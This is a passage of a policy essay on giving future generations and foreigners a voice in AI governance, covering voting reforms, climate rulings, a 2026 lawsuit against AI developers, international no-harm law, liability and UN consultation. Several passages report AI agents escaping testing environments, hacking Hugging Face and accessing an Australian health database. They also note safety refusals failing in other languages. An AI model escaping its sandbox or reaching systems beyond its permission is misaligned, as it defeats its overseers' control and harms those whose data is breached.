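One objection is that parents might use the extra ballot for themselves, which would give them two votes while their childless neighbors have one. Parents' interests do overlap with their children's, as the rapid passage of California's chatbot law suggests. But that overlap means the reform would mostly increase the influence of children who already have powerful allies. It would do less for migrants' children, unless parents without citizenship could cast the ballots too.

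Neither reform gives a vote to people born after 2100. A 16-year-old voter in 2026 can expect to live into the 2090s, and so has a selfish reason to care about most of the century. That may make elections slightly less short-sighted, but voters of any age can ignore what happens after they die.

### Letting a minority delay a law

The philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli proposes giving more power to legislators who worry about future people instead of creating a new office. If at least a third of the legislature believed that a bill could seriously harm future people, they could delay it until after the next election or demand a referendum, which would give voters a chance to think about it. Because the legislators would be elected, the proposal largely avoids the objection that nobody authorized the representative. The majority could still pass the bill if voters supported it.

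Finland once had a more general delay power, which let a third of its parliament hold over most ordinary bills, on any subject, until after the next election. This gave governments a reason to form broad coalitions and let opposition parties bargain by threatening delay. Parliament shortened the delay in 1987 and abolished most of the power in 1992. Ekeli's version would apply only to bills that could harm future people, but a party could easily claim that a bill it disliked would do so.

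For AI, the bigger problem is that much of the danger comes from what the law already lets companies do. Delaying a bill doesn't stop anyone from training or releasing a model, and a minority could use the same power to delay safety rules by arguing that slower medical progress would hurt future patients. The power would be more useful against laws that remove protections. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1, but if it had survived, a third of the senators could have delayed the bill under Ekeli's rule.

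### When judges should protect outsiders

Many judges don't answer to voters, which makes it awkward for them to overrule politicians who do. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), the American legal scholar John Hart Ely argued that judges should usually leave policy to elected politicians but step in when the political process is failing. He thought it was failing when people in power make it hard for others to replace them, or when a majority systematically disadvantages people it has no electoral reason to consider.

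Ely's main remedy for outsiders, which he called "virtual representation", is to tie their interests to those of voters. If a state has to tax visitors and residents at the same rate, it can't raise visitors' taxes without angering its own voters. A rule requiring exported facial recognition systems to meet the same standards as those sold at home would work similarly, because foreigners would share the protection that voters had won for themselves.

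Noncitizens living in the United States fit Ely's argument well. In 1971 the Supreme Court struck down state laws that denied them welfare benefits, but in 1976 it gave Congress much more freedom to treat them differently from citizens. ICE benefits from that freedom because it is a federal agency. Foreigners abroad have even less protection in American courts. The Supreme Court wrote in 2020 that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution.

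### The German and Montana climate rulings

Judges have a stronger legal basis for protecting future people when a constitution mentions them. Averchenkova and colleagues report that fewer than 10 national constitutions referred to "future generations" before the late 1960s, but more than half did by 2021. Germany's has since 1994.

In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that a climate law already threatened young people's freedom because it left too much of the work of cutting emissions until after 2030. The law required a 55% cut from 1990 levels by 2030 but left most of the plan for later years open. The judges used an estimate that Germany could emit 6.7 billion tons of carbon dioxide from 2020 onward and still do its share to limit warming. Under the law, less than a billion tons of that would have remained after 2030, and young Germans would then have faced drastic restrictions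 on how they lived. By the end of June, parliament had raised the 2030 target to 65% and set a goal of climate neutrality by 2045.

The people who brought the German climate case were alive, so the court didn't need to decide whether someone born in 2100 has rights. Some of them lived in Bangladesh and Nepal. The court agreed to hear their claims but left open whether Germany had a duty to protect them, and found no violation. The argument that future climate restrictions would limit people's freedom didn't help them either, because German restrictions wouldn't apply to them abroad. The ruling protected them only because lower German emissions reduce warming in other countries too.

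In *Held v. Montana*, sixteen young people sued their state over a law that stopped officials from considering greenhouse gases in environmental reviews. The youngest was two when the case began. Montana's constitution promises a clean and healthful environment "for present and future generations". A judge ruled for the young people in 2023, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the ruling six to one in 2024. Montana had argued that its emissions were too small to affect the climate, but the court didn't think this excused the state from its duty. Legislators responded in 2025 by narrowing the emissions a review must cover.

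German legislators later weakened their climate law too, relaxing its yearly targets for individual sectors, such as transport, in 2024 while keeping the overall goals. In both places the ruling made elected politicians act but left them considerable control over what happened next.

The German reasoning would be hard to apply to AI because judges could subtract planned emissions from a carbon budget, and nobody can calculate a similar budget for AI risk. The Montana ruling transfers more easily, because it required officials to consider a harm without specifying how much of it to allow. A court could require an agency to consider how a model might affect people abroad or later generations, if a law or constitution gave it grounds to do so. Officials could still approve the model's release after considering the harm, as with British arms sales to Saudi Arabia.

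### The November 2026 lawsuit

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on that date, and from letting AI direct research into more capable AI (Hetzscholdt, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, 2026). The nonprofits accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, a harm to public health and enjoyment (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

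The first paragraph of the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) gives examples of AI systems acting without human control, including one that gained access to an Australian government healthcare database. But the Australian patients aren't plaintiffs, and neither are future people. Under California's unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property. According to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the nonprofits that sued say they had to divert resources from other work to address the dangers of AI.

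In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc*, the California Supreme Court held that an organization can sue if it spent resources responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission, as long as it wasn't just preparing for the lawsuit (Evans, 2023). The plaintiff, a doctors' association, estimated that its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to an insurer's policy. A charity that supports hospitals in Ghana might be able to sue on the same basis if it had to spend money defending them against AI-assisted attacks.

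Even if the nonprofits win, people abroad won't receive money, because this law doesn't provide for damages. Money would be a poor remedy for the worst harms anyway. The complaint cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

A court order to stop building a model could do much more for people abroad. The California Supreme Court's *McGill v. Citibank, N.A.* (2017) describes a public injunction as one that mainly prevents unlawful acts from injuring the general public in the future. It is unclear whether that public includes people in Ghana, but an order that kept a model from being built would protect them from it either way. They would also lose any benefits the model would have brought. Nobody in the case represents the foreign patients who might have gained from it, though the companies have a strong incentive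 to bring up those benefits.

The order would do little about separable harms, such as the use of existing software to identify protesters, because it would cover only more capable systems. A company might also be able to continue by moving its research and training to another state, since the unfair competition law, as the law firm Littler explains, doesn't apply to conduct outside California. The order wouldn't affect developers in China.

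Hetzscholdt thinks the nonprofits have much better evidence of danger than legal grounds for such a broad order. That seems right, since judges are more used to stopping a particular practice than a whole line of research. A narrower order could still help outsiders, for example by requiring independent tests before a release. If the case gets far enough, the nonprofits could also demand internal documents, though the companies would probably ask the court to keep them secret.

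State governments are elected, so they have a stronger claim to represent the public than these nonprofits do, and some have also gone to court. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. The eight states also want to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. All these states are acting for their own residents, but slower development of self-improving AI would affect everyone.

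Californians have already narrowed this route to court once. Before 2004, anyone could sue under the state's unfair competition law on behalf of the general public, even without having lost anything. A lawyer in San Francisco could have sued for patients in Accra or people not yet born. Business groups and others complained that lawyers were using the law to bring frivolous cases against small companies, and voters approved Proposition 64, which limited private suits to people and organizations with losses of their own.

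## International duties and a voice for other nations

Californian voters were free to repeal the rule that let a lawyer in San Francisco sue on behalf of patients in Accra, but they can't repeal a duty that the United States owes to Ghana under international law. American officials may still be able to ignore that duty if nobody can enforce it.

### The no-harm rule

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted down a valley into Washington State and damaged crops and forests. The American farmers had no vote in Canada, but their government took up the case and Canada agreed to arbitration. In 1941 the arbitrators ruled that no country may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that sends fumes into another country and causes serious injury there. They relied partly on American cases, including Georgia's 1907 victory over the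 copper smelters in Tennessee. Canada paid $428,000 in all, and the smelter had to keep its emissions within limits that depended on the season and the weather.

The ruling developed into the no-harm rule, which requires each state to take due care that activities on its territory do not cause significant damage in other states. In 1996 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, recognized a version of the rule as part of general international law, which binds states even without a treaty.

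In 2001 the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, wrote 19 articles applying the rule to hazardous activities. Under the articles, a government should make operators get permission in advance, and should assess the danger before granting it. If an activity risks significant harm abroad, the government should notify the countries concerned and consult them about prevention. "Risk" includes a low probability of disastrous harm, which is what many people fear from AI. The articles never became a treaty, but parts of them restate law that already binds states.

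The 2001 articles don't specify how much weight foreigners should get. When countries negotiate over prevention, they should balance the possible harm abroad against the activity's benefits at home, among other factors. That could justify a weight well below 100%. Another article is stricter and requires a state to give foreign victims the same access to its courts as its own people, unless the countries have agreed otherwise.

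The articles also cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. This excludes, for example, the damage that one country's interest rates do to another's economy. It is unclear whether the articles would apply if patients died because a cyberattack shut down their hospital. The deaths are physical harm, but they were caused through software, and a criminal chose to inflict the harm. UN members agreed in 2015 that states should not knowingly let people use their territory for wrongful acts online. That commitment is voluntary, and several governments, including Britain's, doubt that a binding version exists.

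In July 2025 the ICJ applied the no-harm rule to climate change, in a unanimous advisory opinion that the General Assembly had requested after a campaign led by Vanuatu. The court said states must use all the means at their disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. A government could break the law by licensing or subsidizing fossil fuel production without due care. The court also said a country can be responsible even when many others contribute to the damage. That could matter for AI if someone in one country uses a second country's model to attack a third.

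### The argument that states must already regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They rely on the right to life rather than the no-harm rule:

1. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. Under this principle, governments should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against a danger that could be serious and irreversible.
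2. Human rights law requires states to protect people's lives, as well as not to take them.
3. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause extinction, but generally accept that the chance is above zero.
4. So states must regulate AI to reduce that chance.

Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. The third step is also too weak to support the conclusion by itself, since a chance above zero could be one in a trillion. They offer better evidence, including a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

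A lawyer using this argument against a government would first have to show that its officials could foresee the danger. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said that states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life. The American government can hardly call AI-assisted cyberattacks unforeseeable, because Executive Order 14409 defines the models it covers by their hacking ability.

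AI agents that escape their developers' control are also becoming easier to foresee. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. President Trump has called concerns about AI risk a "hoax", according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). Dismissing the risk in this way would be a weak defense, because the legal test includes what a government should have known. Human extinction is harder to call foreseeable, since nothing like it has happened.

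The lawyer would also have to show that the government failed to take due care. How much care a state owes depends on what it can do, so the United States, with its control over leading developers, would owe more than Ghana. The ICJ's climate opinion also lets judges consider non-binding international standards. If enough governments endorsed independent testing before release, a country that let its companies skip such tests would find it harder to claim it had taken due care.

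Causation would be difficult to prove in many cyberattacks because they are hard to trace to a particular model. It is much easier to prove when a company's own agent breaks into a foreign database. A government can also breach its duty to assess a danger even if no harm follows. In 2015 the ICJ found that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road along its border with Nicaragua without first assessing the environmental effects. The court reached this finding even though Nicaragua hadn't proved that the road did significant damage, but it awarded Nicaragua no money.

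Jurisdiction is the weakest part of the argument for people abroad, because human rights treaties generally protect only people within a state's jurisdiction. The Human Rights Committee thinks a state should also prevent companies based on its territory from foreseeably and directly threatening lives elsewhere. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a similar view of environmental damage in 2017. But in 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected an attempt by six young Portuguese people to hold 32 other countries responsible for those countries' emissions. The United States has long denied that the treaty on civil and political rights applies outside its territory, and China has never ratified it.

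The no-harm rule avoids this problem because it is meant to protect other states. But it does little for protesters whose own government bought the surveillance software and so won't complain.

### Who should pay for harm abroad

The law is simpler for satellite crashes. Under a 1972 treaty, a country that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if nobody was careless. In 1978 a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the cleanup, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. The United States, Russia and China all belong to the treaty, so leading powers have sometimes accepted strict liability toward countries with no comparable technology. But the treaty also gives them a right to compensation for damage from each other's satellites.

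Tran also considers strict liability for AI, shared compensation funds, and "channeling", which makes one party legally responsible for the whole harm. Treaties on nuclear accidents channel liability to the plant's operator, so victims don't have to work out which supplier made the faulty part. If a medical chatbot misled a patient, channeling liability to the American developer of the underlying model would give the patient a defendant that could afford to pay. But it might also lead the developer to stop offering models in poorer countries.

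Liability can change a government's decisions even if its opinion of foreigners stays the same. Suppose it gives harm abroad a weight of w, and its companies must pay for a share p of that harm. If the companies' owners live at home, the government counts their payments in full. It therefore acts as if its weight were

p + (1 − p)w

For a government that starts with a weight of 5%, the results are as follows.

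| Share of harm abroad that companies pay for | Effective weight on foreigners |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 14.5% |
| 50% | 52.5% |
| 100% | 100% |

Nuclear treaties let countries cap the operator's liability. With a $10 billion cap, a company would pay for all of a $10 billion disaster but only a tenth of a $100 billion one. The worst harms would effectively get the least weight, and no payment could make up for extinction.

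Tran sorts cross-border risks by complexity and urgency. Private insurance works best for simple losses with identifiable victims, and some insurers are already testing policies that cover chatbots' false statements. After a larger disaster, governments might have to pay whatever insurers can't. Tran asks why taxpayers should underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccines, may not clearly provide a public good. Victims in countries with weak insurance markets might also struggle to get compensation from a system based on private insurance. Tran does not propose a specific institution because the political obstacles to a binding agreement are so large.

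When asked at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown in November 2026, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said a developer should have to pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She also said Barbados should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency, and that the switch had to be "a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The switch would help if a model that Barbadians were using became dangerous, but it wouldn't stop an attacker using the model in another country.

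### Impact assessment across borders

Liability is useful mainly after something has gone wrong. The Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty on environmental assessment, gives people abroad a chance to be heard before harm occurs. Its members include most European countries and Canada. The table shows how it works and what an AI version might require.

| Step under the Espoo Convention | Possible AI version |
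|---|---|
| Check whether a listed project, such as a nuclear plant or large dam, is likely to cause significant harm abroad | Check whether a model crosses a danger threshold, such as a level of skill at hacking |
| Notify the affected countries no later than the public at home | Notify other governments before release, or before heavy use inside the company |
| Study the effects and reasonable alternatives | Test the model in foreign languages and against software common abroad, and consider a limited or later release |
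| Give the public in those countries the same chance to comment as the public at home | Publish a summary that leaves out details useful to attackers |
| Take the comments into account and explain the final decision | Explain why the model is safe enough to release |

The foreign-language tests could find harms that English-speaking voters would never notice. Models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to a brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI quoted by allAfrica. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to make a poison in English but answer the same question in Twi, a language spoken in Ghana. That harm would be separable and fairly cheap to test for.

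The convention lets foreigners comment on a project but not block it. In 2016 its compliance committee found that Britain had breached the treaty by approving a nuclear plant at Hinkley Point without notifying the countries an accident might affect. Britain then invited their comments, and construction continued.

An AI version would also have to be much faster. Governments can take months to consult neighbors about a power plant that will operate for decades, whereas the American testing framework gives officials at most 30 days. A model could also affect people in every country, not just the limited number of neighbors a nuclear plant has. To avoid negotiating with 190 governments, the US government could send its assessment to the UN's scientific panel or a few regional bodies. It has no treaty obligation to do either, since it signed the Espoo Convention but never ratified it.

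### Enforcement against the United States or China

The Trail arbitration worked because Canada agreed to it. The ICJ likewise can't decide a dispute between two countries unless both accept its authority. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in 1985, while Nicaragua was suing it over its support for rebels there. After losing in 1986, it refused to comply and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to do so. China also has a veto and doesn't accept the court's general authority.

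| Route | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| ICJ judgment | Needs the consent of the state accused |
| ICJ advisory opinion | Doesn't bind anyone |
| Security Council resolution | The United States and China can veto it |
| Lawsuit against the company where it is based | Victims must prove the cause and persuade a foreign court to hear them |
| Lawsuit against the company where the harm happened | The company may have no assets there |
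| Conditions on selling in a market | Works best for large markets |

An advisory opinion may be the easiest of these to get, because no country has a veto in the General Assembly. The Assembly could ask whether the no-harm rule covers frontier AI, as it asked about the climate. The opinion wouldn't force American or Chinese officials to act, but other governments could use it to justify conditions on companies that want their business.

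Conditions on market access would probably put more pressure on developers. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security to gain access to markets. By then, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. The European Union buys enough that a company would care about losing its sales there. Barbados, with about 280,000 people, would need to act with its neighbors.

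The United States has openly opposed anything more binding. At the Security Council in September 2026, Michael Kratsios, who advises the White House on science, said that international talks about AI must not turn into "global governance". Yet the Center on International Cooperation, which reports the speech, also describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. That is consistent with reciprocity, because each country can badly hurt the other. Ghana and Barbados may benefit from such a deal but have no part in it.

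### Where other countries can be heard

Countries that can't enforce a duty can still try to influence the rules. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

| Body or proposal | Who takes part | What it can do | Main limit |
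|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 independent experts | Assess the evidence on AI | Can't demand data from companies or prescribe policy |
| Global Dialogue | UN members, companies and other groups | Give every government a hearing | Makes no binding rules |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Governments that join | Promote shared AI development | China leads it, and its power over developers is unclear |
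| Finland and Norway's call | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Put pressure on companies and other governments | Neither the United States nor China signed at launch |

The two UN bodies deal only with nonmilitary AI, so they can't do much about autonomous weapons, but they have brought more countries into discussions of AI. According to UN Secretary-General António Guterres, 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July, had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Small countries depend on the scientific panel more than large ones do, because few could investigate something like the Hugging Face attack on their own.

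China's president, Xi Jinping, presented WAICO in Shanghai that same month, with a pitch aimed at poorer countries. In The Global's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026), Emrys Schoemaker compares it with the UN's approach and two American ones. The first is Pax Silica, an alliance that ties access to chips and minerals to political alignment. The second, proposed by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is an industry-funded body answerable to Washington that would check frontier models before they reach the American market. Schoemaker worries that states with little capacity of their own will feel they must "accept this patron or that one".

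The Finnish and Norwegian leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on September 21. It asks companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments would share reports of serious incidents, and UN members would "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Such an institution would help countries that can't test models themselves, but the call only proposes exploring it. The signatories include Kenya and South Africa, so support for caution isn't limited to rich countries. The signatories also want to avoid widening the gap in access to AI's benefits.

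At Bridgetown, Guterres called for talks on a framework for managing AI risk, with shared safety measures and independent oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants the framework within a year. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power.

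### What governments said at the UN in September 2026

The General Assembly's annual debate shows what other countries would ask for if they had more influence. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements, compared with five four years earlier. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, collected the views of 11 governments, including these:

| Country | What its government asked for |
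|---|---|
| Barbados | Rules that every state has had a chance to shape |
| Türkiye | A UN convention on AI |
| Pakistan | Limits on the pace of AI that don't become "gatekeeping" |
| Bangladesh | Technology transfer, training and affordable access |
| India | The right of each nation to develop its own models |
| Nigeria | A future not surrendered to "paranoia" |
| Argentina | No regulation in advance of harm |

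Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI and wanted humans to keep control of it. But he warned the Security Council that safety could become "a strategy of technological exclusion" if a few countries set the pace while restrictions held back the rest, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). The June ban on foreigners using Fable shows why he might worry.

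Nigeria was more optimistic about AI. Its speech, published by Premium Times as *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026), compares AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's. The speech suggests that much of the anxiety about AI comes from distrust between nations, but it also warns that cyberattacks exploit the gaps between countries' defenses.

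Jahangir and Hendrix's selection of speeches isn't a random sample, and diplomats may ask for technology because they think it is easier to get than a veto. Still, the speeches are little evidence that other nations mainly want the United States to regulate AI more strictly. Several want access to AI, or a say in the rules, at least as much.

### When counting foreigners favors looser rules

Suppose the United States could restrict a model to American customers. The restriction would prevent $3 billion of harm to Americans, after subtracting lost sales, and $5 billion of harm to foreigners. But foreigners would also lose $20 billion of benefits from using the model, leaving them $15 billion worse off overall. The restriction is therefore worthwhile for a government only if it gives foreigners less than 20% of the weight it gives Americans. In this case, caring more about foreigners is a reason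 not to restrict the model.

A delay that protects everyone is a harder case. Dunya News reports an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could, under the right conditions, raise sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4% over the next decade. The region produces roughly $2 trillion a year, so 4% is about $80 billion. If the gain grows evenly, a one-year delay would cost the region around $8 billion in each of the next ten years, or $80 billion in all.

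If a global catastrophe killed five-ninths of humanity, the minimum in Shulman and Thornley's definition, and sub-Saharan Africa lost the same share, about 720 million of its 1.3 billion people would die. If we value each life at $1.4 million, one-fifth of the figure they use for Americans, the one-year delay is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by about 0.008 percentage points. So even a government that cared only about Africans could reasonably want a delay if it thought the danger was serious and the delay would reduce it that much.

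The choice between access and caution is also less stark than it looks from these numbers, because slowing down the most advanced models needn't cut anyone off from existing ones. The World Bank thinks developing countries need better electricity, internet access and skills to gain the most from AI, and a pause at OpenAI wouldn't stop them from improving these. Access and caution conflict most when a government protects its own people by keeping foreigners out, and much less when it requires safety tests in more languages.

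### Whether governments speak for their people

A foreign ministry can report what its government wants, which may differ from what the country's people want. For example, a ruler who asks for fewer restrictions on AI exports may want surveillance cameras that can identify protesters, while the protesters would prefer that no company sold such cameras. According to the research institute V-Dem, about seven in ten people live under autocracies, so this problem affects a large share of the foreigners whose interests are at stake.

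Elections help, but a party can win on jobs and security without voters considering its views on AI. Any government, elected or not, may also want technology on terms that suit the capital better than the provinces. The Democratic Republic of Congo's prime minister linked AI infrastructure to the country's minerals, including cobalt. In their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), the Forum and the Global South Alliance complain that communities in poorer countries supply the minerals, land, water and labor for AI but have little power to shape it or share the benefits. Congo's government could exchange cobalt for data centers and still leave mining towns worse off.

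These campaigners agree with many governments on some issues, such as public investment in computing power. But nobody elected them either, so their views can't establish what people in Congo or Ghana want.

Other states should therefore treat a government's statement as stronger evidence of what its people want on some subjects than on others. Ghana's government represents patients who want their hospital to be safe fairly well, because it has little reason to want the hospital attacked. An autocrat represents dissidents poorly, so when a government asks to buy a system for watching its own people, other states shouldn't treat its consent as the people's consent.

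### A global consultation on AI

People could also speak for themselves. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes a worldwide consultation in three tiers:

1. AI systems ask people around the world what they want from AI and what it should never do, then summarize the answers. This could produce a draft within months.
2. People from many countries discuss the draft online in real time, with AI systems as facilitators.
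3. Countries hold local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly then accepts, amends or replaces the earlier text.

Landemore, a political theorist who studies citizens' assemblies, would rather start with the third tier but thinks there may not be time. Chatbots offer a shortcut because ChatGPT alone has more than a billion monthly users. The result would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite even though no court can enforce it.

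Companies have already tried parts of this. In 2022 Meta brought together almost 6,500 people in 32 countries for small online discussions of bullying in virtual reality. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on those principles. In some areas its answers were less biased than those of a model trained on the company's own principles. In 2025 an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 users of Anthropic's model Claude in 159 countries within a week. So large consultations are feasible, but companies can easily ignore the results. When Anthropic published new principles for Claude in January 2026, it relied on a small internal team, outside experts and the model itself, with no public consultation.

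The first tier's sample would also be unrepresentative. About a quarter of the world's people are offline, and many others don't use chatbots. Suppose 60% of a billion users want faster AI development, but only 30% of the other 7 billion people do. A survey of 100 million users would show 60% support with almost no sampling error, but support among all 8 billion people would be about 34%, and surveying more users wouldn't reduce the difference.

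Landemore accepts that the sample may be unrepresentative but replies that many constitutions we now consider legitimate began with worse exclusions, such as leaving out women. That is true, but women lived under those constitutions for generations before they could change them, and some decisions about AI may be harder to reverse. The first draft should therefore have little authority until the later tiers have corrected it.

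The models could distort the answers too. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which compared 25 frontier models with surveys of people in 88 countries. Some models' responses were more secular or individualist than those of any society surveyed. If such a model summarized a million answers from Nigeria in one page, it might leave out the views most distinctive to Nigerians.

Companies would also be consulting the public about their own products, so they could ask people what they want AI to do for them without asking whether to delay the next model. Landemore suggests having several models debate the summary so that outsiders can see where their answers differ, but concedes that a few companies would still control all the models. It would be safer for an independent body to write the questions, choose the sample and keep the original answers for researchers to check.

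### Evidence from earlier global assemblies

Assemblies chosen by lottery handle the sampling problem better. In 2021 the Global Assembly brought 100 people together online to discuss the climate crisis. Its organizers picked 100 places at random, with crowded areas more likely to be chosen, and local groups recruited candidates nearby. A second lottery chose members who roughly matched the world's population by age, sex and education. The members presented a declaration at that year's UN climate conference in Glasgow, but they had no formal role in the negotiations, and any effect on the outcome is hard to find.

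A larger exercise in 2009 had a similar problem. About 4,000 people in 38 countries met on the same day to discuss climate change. Roughly nine in ten thought it was urgent to reach a deal at the Copenhagen conference that December, but the governments left without a binding treaty.

Both exercises showed that ordinary people from very different countries can discuss a technical subject and agree on recommendations, but they are weak evidence that governments will act on those recommendations. National assemblies have had more effect when someone had promised to respond. Irish voters legalized abortion in a 2018 referendum after a citizens' assembly recommended it, but Ireland had a parliament that could call the vote, and there is no world parliament to receive a global assembly's advice on AI.

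A lottery of individuals also wouldn't give Barbados what Mottley asked for. In an assembly of 100 people chosen in proportion to population, India would have about 18 members, China 17 and the United States four. Ghana would have about a one in three chance of getting a member, and Barbados about one in 300. The lottery gives each person an equal chance of a seat, while the General Assembly gives each state one vote, and a small country can reasonably want both.

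*A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, by Tim Davies and his co-authors, proposes connecting citizens' discussions to the UN. It asks the people who run AI governance meetings to create "docking points", where they would have to hear and consider what assemblies around the world had concluded. This is an advocate's proposal, and the organizers could consider the advice without acting on it. They could also ask each government to reply in writing and explain which recommendations it rejects. They could try this at the second Global Dialogue, in New York on May 3–4, 2027, starting with how long people would wait for a more capable model if the wait made it safer in their own language. That question would separate the desire for access from the desire for caution.
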